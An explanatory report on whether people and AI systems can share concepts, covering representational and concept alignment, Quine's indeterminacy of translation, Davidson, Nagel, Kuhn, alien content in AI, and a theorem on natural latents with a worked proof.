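# Can humans and advanced AI systems share concepts and understand each other?

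## What would it mean for people and an AI to share an ontology?

An ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a mind or a model uses to describe the world. Two neighbours have ontologies that overlap heavily. Both divide the street outside into road, pavement and parked cars, so one can ask the other to move the car without explaining what a car is. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, develops its ontology differently, through training on large amounts of text, pictures or other data. Its ontology may match the human one closely, only in some areas, or only superficially. Where the two differ, people and machines may still be able to learn each other's concepts. Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have all worked on parts of this problem, often under different names.

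### The basic terms

An ontology consists largely of concepts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes as "the building blocks of thoughts". In an example from Shea's *Concepts* (2024), someone who thinks that birds fly combines a concept of birds with a concept of flying, and on seeing a bird in the garden can predict that it may fly off. Shea uses the word only for elements of deliberate conscious thought, so under that definition we would have to decide whether a machine is conscious before asking about its concepts. This report therefore uses a looser definition, in which a concept is a way of grouping or describing things that a person or system uses to predict, reason or act.

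Shea also separates a concept from the information a thinker stores with it. A patient who believes that arthritis can occur in the muscles still has a concept of arthritis, but is wrong about the disease. So the patient and a doctor can mean the same thing by "arthritis" while believing quite different things about the disease.

A world-model is what a person or system has learned about how the world works and uses to make predictions. A commuter who expects the train to run late whenever it snows is relying on one. World-models often contain latent variables, which are quantities that the person or system doesn't observe directly but assumes in order to explain what it does observe. For example, a parent who attributes a child's fever and runny nose to flu is explaining the symptoms by a virus the parent can't see.

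A representation is the way a system encodes information about something, as the height of the column in a thermometer encodes the temperature. A neural network encodes information in its activations, which are the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing an input. Not every such list counts as a representation. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) takes a pragmatic view, in which what happens inside a system is a representation to the extent that it works like one in producing the system's behaviour.

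A network develops its representations during training, without anyone writing them in by hand. It is a stack of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives according to adjustable weights and passes on the results, called activations. Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes an example, and the training program compares the output with the desired one (for a language model, the word that actually came next in the text). The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the activations carry information that helped to reduce the error. For example, a language model continuing "she painted the door" does better if its activations distinguish colours from foods.

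Training can produce structure in a network's representations that nobody specified. Shea notes that language models, which learn about words from the other words they appear with, may in some cases reflect structure in the world, such as the visual relations between colours. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, a network's representations depend not only on what is useful for its task but also on which features it already encoded before training and which ones it picks up most readily, so two networks that perform a task equally well can encode it differently.

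### Four things that sharing can mean

It is easy to say that a person and a machine "share" a concept without saying what has to match. There are at least four candidates:

- They make the same predictions.
- They treat the same items as similar. The degree to which two systems do so is their representational alignment, a term that has nothing to do with shared goals.
- Their concepts translate: from one party's description of a thing, it is possible to work out the other's.
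- Each can use the other's concepts in its own reasoning.

A small example pulls these apart. Ana sorts animals by where they live and Ben sorts them by descent. (Cleo, who sorts by diet, matters a little later.)

| Animal | Ana: habitat | Ben: descent | Cleo: main diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | sea | mammal | fish |
| Penguin | sea | bird | fish |
| Horse | land | mammal | plants |
| Ostrich | land | bird | plants |
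| Manatee | sea | mammal | plants |

Suppose Ana and Ben have known dolphins, penguins, horses and ostriches for years but have never heard of a manatee. They agree on all the facts about the four animals they know, such as that penguins and ostriches lay eggs and that horses don't live in the sea. But Ana groups them by where they live, and Ben groups them into mammals and birds. Asked for the odd one out among dolphin, penguin and horse, Ana picks the horse and Ben picks the penguin. You can't work out Ben's label for an animal from Ana's, because her "sea animals" include one mammal and one bird. They also don't reason with each other's concepts. If they are told only that a manatee is a mammal, Ben expects it to suckle its young, but Ana, who has never had a use for the word "mammal", expects nothing in particular.

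Ana and Ben made the same predictions because each had learned the four animals one by one, and they stopped agreeing at the first unfamiliar creature. Agreement on every possible case would still not show that two systems work alike. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs, bubblesort and quicksort, which always return the same sorted list. Bubblesort keeps swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, while quicksort splits the list around a chosen item and then sorts each part. A difference in behaviour, however, does show that two systems differ internally, either in their representations or in how they turn representations into behaviour.

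Cleo's case shows how judgements of similarity can mislead. She agrees with Ana about every odd one out among the four familiar animals, because the sea animals in that set happen to be the fish-eaters. They disagree once the manatee is included, because it lives in the water but eats plants. Experiments on real networks can mislead in the same way. An object's shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that this can hide how much people and image recognisers rely on different features.

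Finally, people can translate a concept without being able to use it fully. Ben can tell Ana that a mammal is an animal that feeds its young on milk. Ana can then translate his word into her own terms, and can sort the manatee correctly once she sees one with a calf, but she may still draw none of the conclusions Ben draws easily about hair, lungs, or which animals are related. For many of the theorists Shea surveys, having a concept requires being able to recombine it freely. Someone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji, and can put any other person they have a concept of in either place. Sorting alone doesn't show this ability. English speakers hear "r" and "l" as sharply different categories, and Shea points out that they can do so without being able to think about either sound. A network might likewise separate wolves from dogs in its activations without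 having a concept of either that it could reason with.

### Overlapping sets of concepts

Been Kim, who studies what goes on inside AI systems, draws the human and machine ontologies as overlapping sets. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) reproduces the diagram. Set H contains the concepts people have, and set M contains the machine's. The overlap contains the concepts they share, while the rest of H contains concepts only people have and the rest of M contains concepts only the machine has.

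Hewitt and colleagues offer a famous move in the board game Go as a possible example of a concept that only machines have. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in their second game surprised expert observers. They suggest that the move may have reflected a general pattern that human players had not thought of. Some machine concepts like this may be alien, meaning that nobody can in practice put them in terms people understand, but people might learn others, perhaps with the help of new words. Kim's 2022 keynote *Beyond interpretability* had already set the goal of an imperfect but useful language in which people could learn from AI.

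Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts people and machines seem to share would turn out to differ on close inspection. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers reported in 2017, a single activation value that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They propose writing the machine's version as "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from what people call sentiment. They describe the idea that people and machines conceptualise the world differently as a premise of the paper, not a result.

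The picture is also limited because it places each concept either inside the overlap or outside it, when a concept could be shared in some of the four ways and not in others. The sentiment neuron matched human labels reasonably well on one collection of sentences, which is agreement in prediction. Separate tests are needed to tell whether the network and people treat the same reviews as similar, or whether the network draws conclusions from "positive" like those a reader would draw. The size of the overlap therefore depends on which test is used.

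An optimist might reply that human and AI concepts have overlapped more as models have grown, and will eventually overlap completely. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the gap could seem to narrow while machines were still approaching human performance, but they expect superhuman systems to widen it again, since "by definition, we do not yet know how to do what we can't". This inference seems hasty. A student can follow a proof they could never have found, so being unable to match a performance doesn't by itself show that we can't understand the concepts behind it.

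### Understanding in two directions

A system can understand a person well even if the person has little idea how the system works, and the reverse is also possible. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes "Aligning AI to Humans", which means building human specifications into the system, from "Aligning Humans to AI", which means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to it. The second name sounds as if people should conform to the system. *Rationalize* (2026) describes the task more modestly, as helping users see how a system's data, concepts and perspective differ from their own, and when the difference should prompt trust, scepticism or intervention.

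Failures in both directions can occur in one short exchange. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The requester wants bold shapes, little text and something a child could make out from across the room. The system produces bright colours and cartoons. Both readings fit the words, and the requester can't see the mismatch until the poster appears. Even then, the requester has to guess which part of the interpretation went wrong. Asking the system to "make it less childish" might change the lettering but leave all the text in place.

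Subramonyam and colleagues propose that the system show how it interpreted the request (here, that "appealing" refers to colour, lettering and imagery) so that the requester can correct it. They do not assume that this display accurately reflects the model's internal state, so it could help the requester fix the poster without showing how the model represents five-year-olds.

This may be enough for many purposes, because communication doesn't require identical minds. On one view that Shea reports, it requires people to think about the same thing and share the information about it that matters in the context. Two people can still shop together if the word "apple" makes one picture a sweet red apple and the other a tart green one.

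### Must people and machines agree on concepts before values?

Much of the concern about advanced AI is about values, meaning whether such systems will pursue what people want. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that attempts to align values skip a necessary first step, which is to align concepts, because people express their values in terms of concepts. If a person and an AI attach different concepts to the same word, they can agree on a sentence and still act on different principles.

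The clearest example from Rane and colleagues involves a child and an adult dividing juice. Young children who watch someone pour equal amounts into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believe that the tall glass holds more. The child and the adult may both want a fair division but will still disagree about which division is fair, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume. Adults can also lack shared concepts. A follower of Aristotle and a follower of Newton both speak of "motion", but the first is explaining changes of quality and the second is explaining the flight of projectiles, and they might not even agree on which scientific questions are worth asking. For machines, Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier from a 2016 paper that had attached the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. A system built on that classifier would have misinterpreted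 an instruction to protect wolves.

These are illustrations, and the machine cases come from systems much older than today's. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, presents a formal version of the idea and an experiment. It starts from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program infers what rewards a person is seeking from how they act. Standard versions assume that the person plans with an accurate picture of how the world works, but real people simplify. A pedestrian who has no concept of a bike lane may stand in one, and an observer who doesn't account for that missing concept could conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

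Write *T* for how the world really responds to actions and *T̃* for the simplified version the person plans with. Compare an observer who assumes *T* with one who takes *T̃* into account. The difference between the resulting plans, in how much reward they earn on the real task, is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\,\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

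Here |*R*|<sup>max</sup> is the largest possible reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The last factor is the biggest gap between the two versions of the world across all situations *s* and actions *a*. The fraction γ/(1−γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so even a small conceptual mismatch can make a planner who looks far ahead lose a lot of reward. The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, and the typical loss may be smaller.

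To test whether such errors arise, the researchers built small grid mazes based on a story. Alice prefers the coffee at a bakery, but the only way there is through buildings she doesn't know are unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food place instead. In the hardest scenario, a simulated Alice reached her favourite goal in only one of three mazes. A program that inferred only her rewards wrongly concluded with high confidence that she preferred the other goal. A program that jointly inferred her rewards and her understanding of the maze identified her preference correctly. When the researchers asked 100 people the same question, 70% answered correctly in the hardest scenario and at least 98% did in each of the other three. Human judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint program's and at 0.76 with the reward-only program's, though each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

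The experiment shows that an observer who ignores a person's concepts can badly misread that person's values, even with flawless reasoning about everything else. This is narrower than the claim that concepts come first. The successful program did not share Alice's concepts. It represented the unlocked buildings, and it succeeded by also representing the fact that she didn't know about them. It inferred her concepts and values at the same time, rather than settling her concepts first. It also had a lot of help, because the researchers specified in advance which one feature of the maze Alice might be missing, and they acknowledge that real settings contain countless more.

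Rane and colleagues' argument appears to conflict with that of Muttenthaler and colleagues, who hold that representational alignment is neither necessary for aligned outputs nor enough to guarantee them. Much of the conflict goes away once we specify which kind of sharing is at stake. A system can act as people wish in the situations where they have checked it, even if its internal representations are very different from theirs. Rane and colleagues' argument is strongest when people want a value to carry over to unchecked cases, because there the system's own concept determines what counts as fair, or as a wolf. Shared concepts wouldn't be sufficient either, since people share most of their concepts and, as Rane and colleagues concede, still disagree about values strongly and often violently.

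In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rank a system's outputs and training pushes the system towards the kind they prefer. The feedback is about behaviour, and Rane and colleagues point out that it is unclear how it affects the system's concepts, or whether it encourages human-like concepts at all.

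## Could a mind have concepts that we cannot translate?

A translator can fail because nothing in her language matches what the other party means. She can also end up with several translations that each fit everything the other party says but contradict one another. Philosophers argued about both possibilities long before anyone built a language model, using remote peoples, past scientists and imaginary aliens as examples.

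### Quine's rabbit

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. She can rely only on what the speakers say and do in situations she can observe. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". She guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations. People agree whenever a rabbit is in view and disagree otherwise.

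The whole remark now has a well-supported translation, roughly "There's a rabbit", but the word on its own doesn't, because it might apply to rabbits, to the attached parts of rabbits, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing doesn't settle which is meant, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit part and a rabbit stage.

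The linguist could point twice at the same running animal and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to rule out that "gavagai" refers to a momentary stage of the animal, since she pointed at a different stage each time. But she needs the local phrase for "is the same as" to ask the question, and she had to guess the meaning of that phrase too.

| | First manual | Second manual |
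|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai" | rabbit | rabbit stage |
| The linking phrase | is the same as | is a stage of the same animal as |
| What a "yes" tells her | this is the same rabbit as that | this is a stage of the same animal as that |

Both answers are true, so the test can't separate the manuals. Quine thought that with enough compensating adjustments, two complete manuals could fit everything the speakers say or would say and still disagree about countless sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* summarises his view as the claim that no expression has a uniquely correct translation. He held that there is no fact about which manual is right, not just that the linguist can't find it out.

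Quine thought that remarks about visible events can be translated fairly securely. So can words like "not", because the linguist can check whether adding a word to a sentence turns a speaker's agreement into disagreement. The translator has the most freedom with theoretical sentences. To tell these people that neutrinos lack mass, for example, a translator would have to coin words or use existing ones in new ways.

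Dolan (1967) replied that Quine's criteria leave out much of the evidence relevant to choosing a translation manual, so the indeterminacy doesn't follow. In practice, linguists prefer the manual on which a short, common word stands for the whole animal. Quine knew this, but he regarded the preference as a convenience rather than a discovery about the speakers.

Someone studying a neural network could look for evidence that Quine's linguist lacks. She could check whether some part of the activations stays constant while one rabbit moves through a video and changes when a similar rabbit replaces it. That would be a reason to say that the network tracks individual rabbits. Quine anticipated appeals to what is inside the head, and answered that a bilingual's nerves would reveal only that person's way of pairing two languages. His answer works less well here because the network evidence concerns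 how a system follows objects, not how anyone translates. A defender of Quine could still say that the network groups together the stages of a single animal. But both descriptions would then lead to the same predictions about the network's behavior, and the choice between them would matter little in practice.

### Could we recognise an untranslatable language?

Quine's linguist always ends up with some translation. Quine's student Donald Davidson asked, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), whether the linguist could ever have good reason to say that no translation was possible. He was arguing against the idea that people may have different conceptual schemes, or systems of categories for organising experience, with no way to translate between them. Davidson ties schemes to languages, so that speakers share a scheme if people can translate between their languages. A wholly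 alien scheme would therefore require a wholly untranslatable language.

A quick argument against the possibility of an untranslatable language is that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity is equally evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson accepted the conclusion but found the argument unsatisfactory, because it comes close to making translatability the definition of language. He therefore looked for a test for language that an activity could pass even if nobody could translate it, and found two candidates in other philosophers' writings.

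One idea Davidson considers is that a language organises the world, or experience. He compares this to organising a closet. You can arrange the shoes and shirts in it, but if someone tells you to leave those alone and organise the closet itself, you won't know what to do. A language likewise needs many separate things to organise. If these are experiences such as losing a button or stubbing a toe, its speakers already divide up experience much as we do.

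The other candidate was that a language, or the theory its speakers hold, fits experience. Davidson argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, is simply a true theory. An alien scheme would then be one that is "largely true but not translatable", and the remaining question is whether we understand that combination. Here he relies on a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski set for any satisfactory theory of truth for a language. For every sentence of the language, the theory must yield a statement of this form:

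> "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half translates the German sentence into English. If a language were untranslatable, we would have nothing to put there. Davidson concludes that we do not understand truth in a language apart from translation, and so have no independent test.

Davidson also considers a way round this. Perhaps we could translate Saturnian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, although we couldn't translate Plutonian ourselves. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. They might tell us so, but then we would have reason to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

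The step from Tarski is the most doubtful part of the argument. Tarski's condition is a requirement on theories of truth stated in our language, and it doesn't obviously follow that a sentence must be translatable to be true. People also sometimes call something a language before anyone can translate it. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, yet archaeologists are confident that it is writing. Davidson could reply that they take its writers to have been people much like us, with goods to count, and so already assume that we could understand most of what they wrote. That is a fair reply about Cretans, but it helps less with a mind whose way of life we can't take for granted.

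Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it allows for smaller gaps. He accepts that one language may have a word with no equivalent in another. We can make sense of such a gap because the two languages share enough other concepts to pick out the same objects. An AI system trained on human writing seems much more likely to differ from us in some of its concepts than in all of them.

Davidson adds that a local difference need not be a difference in concepts. If a ketch sails by and your friend calls it a "yawl", your friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently. (Both boats have two masts, and the position of the smaller one tells them apart.) To interpret anyone, you have to assume that most of their beliefs are true, which is known as the principle of charity. You then attribute the remaining differences to belief or to meaning, whichever makes better sense of the person.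 Davidson holds that no evidence can force the choice. Similarly, we could say that the image classifier that attached the label "wolf" to snow has a false belief about wolves, or that its label stands for a different concept from ours.

### Facts beyond our understanding

Davidson's argument is about what we could recognise as a language. Thomas Nagel attributed a broader idea to Davidson and others, and objected to it. The idea is that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) reconstructs the objection from Nagel's 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. Here, "could conceive of" includes everything people might learn to think about in future, but not what they could grasp only with far greater mental powers.

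Nagel compares us with people whose mental age stays at nine. We can conceive of things that they never will. It seems that beings as far above us as we are above those people might conceive of things that we never could. Nagel's opponents reply that our general idea of something existing can't extend beyond our specific ideas of the kinds of things that exist. Nagel sees no reason to accept this limit. A nine-year-old can understand that there are truths in advanced mathematics without being able to understand those truths.

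Edward thinks Nagel has explained why it is natural to believe in facts beyond us, but hasn't refuted his opponents. They knew they were departing from the natural view, and Nagel doesn't answer their reasons for doing so. Edward then offers a better example. A chess player resigns because her opponent can force checkmate in four moves. A child who knows the rules asks why she gave up. The players explain and demonstrate on the board, but the child can't follow. Tests show the child will never understand explanations of positions this complicated. Yet the explanation uses only concepts the child has, such as a king and a move.

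The example suggests that Nagel and Davidson disagree less than they seem to. A short note, *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, points out that Davidson can hold that our language can express every truth while accepting that we can't understand some of them. Similarly, we might fail to understand a machine's reasoning because it is too long or intricate, even if it contained no unfamiliar concept.

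### Learning a language without translating it

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that successive scientific theories can be incommensurable. In a 1970 passage that Davidson quotes, Kuhn observes that scientists keep using words such as "force", "mass" and "element" after a revolution, but that some of these words now apply to nature differently. Davidson takes "incommensurable" to mean "not intertranslatable" and asks how Kuhn could describe the old theories so well in modern English if we can't translate them.

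Kuhn answers that the incommensurability is local. Most of the vocabulary carries over from one theory to the next, and only a limited group of connected terms causes difficulty. He also distinguishes learning a language from translating it. A historian can learn the old terms as their original users did, and can then teach them to readers, without finding a modern equivalent for each.

Simultaneity in relativity theory, which Davidson mentions as a case of real conceptual change, shows that people can learn a concept that has no direct equivalent in their old terms. For a physicist of the 1880s, two distant flashes either happened at the same time or did not. In relativity theory, they can be simultaneous for someone on a railway platform but not for a passenger on a passing train. Translating the new term as the old "at the same time" produces claims that the older physicist would think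 contradictory. Yet students learn the new concept every year by working through examples that combine it with new ideas about length and motion.

In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, Ana could translate "mammal" into her own terms but could do little with it. Kuhn's learner, by contrast, can reason with a concept that she can't put into her old vocabulary. Davidson might say that once she has learned the term, her language has grown and translation is possible after all. The dispute is then largely about what counts as translation. Either way, failing to translate a concept into our present words doesn't show that we can't learn it.

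### AI systems with alien content

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) applies these arguments to AI. The paper uses "content" for what a statement or a state of a system means, and calls content alien when people have nothing that matches it. In one example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else. The system identifies a crucial factor, which it finds in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high atmospheric pressure. The factor could be an undiscovered disease, or it could be a cause that fits none of our categories, in which case we would hardly know what kind of thing to look for.

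In that case we at least know that the system sorts things by whether they have the factor, and people might learn the category from examples. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a map-making system that can redesign its own methods. It gradually mixes space, time and politics into one layout, until people can no longer recognise the results as maps.

The problem remains even when a system's output is in English. Cappelen and Dever argue that if a system prints "Lucie is high risk", we need some further reason to think that it means what a person would mean by those words.

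They give two reasons why the methods of Quine and Davidson might produce no translation. First, we might see that a system sorts things intelligently but find that none of our categories sort them the same way. This is a small problem for Davidson, who accepts local mismatches. The second and more serious reason is that an interpreter could not start if the system lacked the mental states that the method assumes. Davidson's interpreter assumes that speakers hold certain sentences true and that most of their beliefs are correct. Other versions of the method assume desires, rational action or knowledge.

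One objection to the second reason is that a system without beliefs or desires might also have no content to translate. Cappelen and Dever take this objection seriously, and imagine someone who claims that the position of a pet rock's quartz crystals makes it true that the rock is saying that it's snowing. Anyone who attributes alien content to a machine has to explain why their claim is better than the one about the rock. Cappelen and Dever suggest asking what contents do for us, such as explaining our actions and letting others judge whether we reason well, and then looking for something in the machine that does a similar job.

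Their main example of a language system is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which did little except continue a text. Systems that carry out long tasks and correct their own mistakes give an interpreter more evidence, because we naturally explain such behaviour by goals and information. Whether such goals and information amount to desires and beliefs is a further question.

If translation did fail, Cappelen and Dever see two ways we could still communicate, or come close to it. One, which they call bridging, pairs the machine's content with the nearest content we have. The match might be partial, as when a verbal description captures some of what a painting shows. It might also be a match in use. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they differ in meaning, but a listener who treated one as the other would usually respond sensibly.

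The other way, integration, is to acquire the machine's concept, much as Kuhn's historian acquires an old one. Suppose a system's red light flashes whenever it detects some property, and we introduce the word "gloobish". If "gloobish" just means "whatever makes the red light flash", it gives us a label but no new understanding, so we want it to stand for the property itself. Cappelen and Dever argue that this requires knowing what gives the system's signals their meaning. If meaning comes from causal contact, people might pick up the concept by working alongside the system. Acquiring the concept would be much harder if meaning depended on conventions of trust and truthfulness, because the system might be unable to take part in them.

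The same difficulty would arise in giving instructions to an AI system. Cappelen and Dever use the example of a rule that no AI system may injure a human being. Designers couldn't give that rule as it stands to a system that lacked our concept of injury. They would have to find a concept the system did have that was suitably related to human harm.

### How common are alien concepts?

It may be possible for a machine to have untranslatable concepts without its having many that matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this into a definition and a conjecture. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the causal steps inside it. Take Kim's overlapping sets of machine and human concepts, here written *C*<sub>M</sub> and *C*<sub>H</sub>. The alien concepts, *C*<sub>A</sub>, lie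 among those that only the machine has:

$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H$$

Alien concepts are concepts that play a part in a machine's computation but that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. One conjecture is that generally intelligent neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state it as a claim about human understanding, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In the strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence in a suitable class, and in the weak version they can understand most of it. Both versions allow people as much time as they need, as well as memory aids and other tools. The idea is based on computation theory, where a universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine. Perhaps any mind above some threshold can similarly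 understand any other mind of its class.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, and they leave others to define the "suitable class". They argue that interpretability research needs at least the weak version, since researchers couldn't get far if they couldn't understand most of a model's concepts. That need gives researchers a reason to hope the principle is true, but it isn't evidence for it. The comparison with Turing machines also gives the principle little support. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out every multiplication in a network by hand and still not know why the network gave its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves stress that researchers already know a network's weights exactly without understanding the network.

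The definition also treats "untranslatable" and "incomprehensible" as much the same thing. If Kuhn is right, people could learn some concepts that they can't translate, and those shouldn't count as alien. Edward's chess example raises a different problem, which is that a network could have no alien concepts and still be too complicated for anyone to follow. The strong principle could therefore fail even if the conjecture about concepts were true.

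### What evidence could settle

Observing more behaviour can't settle Quine's thesis, because he defined the rival translation manuals as fitting all possible behaviour. Philosophers still disagree about whether anything else, such as a system's internal workings, counts as evidence about meaning. Davidson's claim about wholly untranslatable languages is also hard to test. If no one could translate some signals, he could say that we had no reason to call them a language. His claim would look weaker if machines used such signals to coordinate complicated work, though translators could then start by relating the signals to the work.

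Nobody could give an example of a fact that humans can't conceive, because describing it would mean conceiving it. Evidence for Nagel's view that such facts exist would therefore have to be indirect. A nine-year-old can notice that adults make good predictions for reasons that never make sense to her, and people might one day be in that position with a machine. Repeated failure to understand the machine's reasons would make Nagel's view more plausible but wouldn't prove it, because a later attempt could succeed.

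Researchers can much more easily test whether people can learn a particular untranslatable concept. A teacher can explain it through examples and then see whether the learner applies it correctly to new cases. Researchers have tried this with chess grandmasters, using ideas from a chess program. Experiments can answer only part of Cappelen and Dever's question. Researchers can investigate whether a system has states that guide its actions as beliefs and desires guide ours, but whether those states have content depends on which theory of content is right.

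A proof or measurements could support the conjecture that vital alien concepts are rare. The next section explains a theorem that guarantees, under certain conditions, that two world-models can be translated. Researchers could also measure how much of a particular network's behaviour they can explain using concepts that people have or can learn. A high figure would support the weak principle for that network, though not for more capable ones built later. If the figure were low, researchers would find it harder to interpret, because the cause could be either poor tools or alien concepts.

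## When is translation between two world-models guaranteed?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, has proposed that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same concepts if they learn about the same world. Under this natural abstraction hypothesis, some ways of grouping things help almost anyone who has to make predictions, so very different learners should all find them. If the hypothesis is true, alien concepts should be rare.

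Babies provide some evidence that different minds form similar concepts. They can learn a new word from a handful of examples, although Quine's problem suggests that many different meanings would fit those examples. Wentworth and Lorell infer in *Natural Latents* (2025) that babies must mostly narrow down the possible meanings before they hear the word. They add that separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar representations, a claim that the next section examines. But babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, so their success is only weak evidence about machines.

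Wentworth and Lorell's main result is a theorem that doesn't depend on this evidence. It gives conditions under which one agent, without knowing how another thinks, can be certain that the other's concepts are enough to reconstruct its own. Few people work on such questions. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in the Shallow Review survey of AI safety research, estimates that the area has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

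### Alice, Bob and two observations

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a world-model that gives a probability to everything they might observe. Both are Bayesian, meaning they revise these probabilities by the rules of probability theory as evidence comes in. We divide the observations into two parts, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. Alice uses a latent variable Λ<sub>A</sub> to explain how the parts are related, and Bob uses Λ<sub>B</sub>, which may look nothing like hers. We want to know when Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

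*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example. A fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools. We then draw two words, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, each at random from that topic's list, which is "cat" and "dog" for animals and "hammer" and "saw" for tools. The pair might be "dog, cat" or "saw, saw", but never "cat, saw".

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how likely every pair of observations is:

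$$P_A[X_1,X_2]=P_B[X_1,X_2]$$

It also assumes that each agent's latent fully explains the connection between the two observations. This condition is called mediation. Once you know the value of the latent, neither observation tells you anything more about the other:

$$P[X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda]=P[X_1\mid\Lambda]\;P[X_2\mid\Lambda]$$

The topic mediates between the two words. If the first word is "dog", you can rule out "saw" as the second, but only because "dog" reveals that the topic is animals. If you knew the topic already, hearing "dog" wouldn't help you guess the second word.

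The remaining condition, redundancy, applies to Alice's latent. Each observation must be enough by itself to work out the latent's value, so there must be functions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> for which

$$\Lambda_A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

The topic also meets this condition, since either word gives it away.

A latent is natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. According to the theorem, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

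Bob's latent doesn't have to be natural. If it tracks both the topic and the first word, Alice can still read off the topic, but Bob's latent is not a function of hers because the topic alone doesn't determine the first word. If both latents are natural, each agent can work out the other's latent from its own.

### Why the theorem is true

Suppose Alice's latent satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation. Her latent equals both *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>), so these two values always match. Bob assigns the same probabilities to the observations as Alice does, so he also expects the values to match.

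Now take any value λ that Bob's latent might have. Let *p* be the probability, given λ, that Alice's latent has some particular value *a*, such as "animals". Then *p* is also the probability that *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) both equal *a*, since they always match. But the two observations are independent given λ, so we can find the same probability by multiplying:

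$$p=P[f_1(X_1)=a\mid\lambda]\times P[f_2(X_2)=a\mid\lambda]=p^2$$

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so once we know Bob's latent, the probability that Alice's equals *a* is either 0 or 1. Since this is true for every possible value *a*, her latent is a function of his.

The other half of the theorem is that the redundancy condition is necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every Bob. One possible Bob uses the first observation, *X*<sub>1</sub>, as his latent. This counts as mediation because once you know *X*<sub>1</sub>, learning it again gives you no more information about *X*<sub>2</sub>. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub>. Another Bob uses *X*<sub>2</sub>, so her latent must also be a function of *X*<sub>2</sub>. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

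This second half needs the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise she could use a latent that has the same value whatever she observes. Every Bob could work out its value, but it would explain nothing about how the two words are related.

The most general conditions are demanding partly because they cover some strange Bobs, such as one who stores his first observation whole and treats it as a concept, though it would be of little use to him. Wentworth and Lorell say that their conditions are the most general ones "absent further constraints". If someone could show that real minds never use such latents, a weaker condition might be enough. A concept that isn't natural may also translate perfectly well into one particular Bob's concepts, but Alice can't be sure of this in advance.

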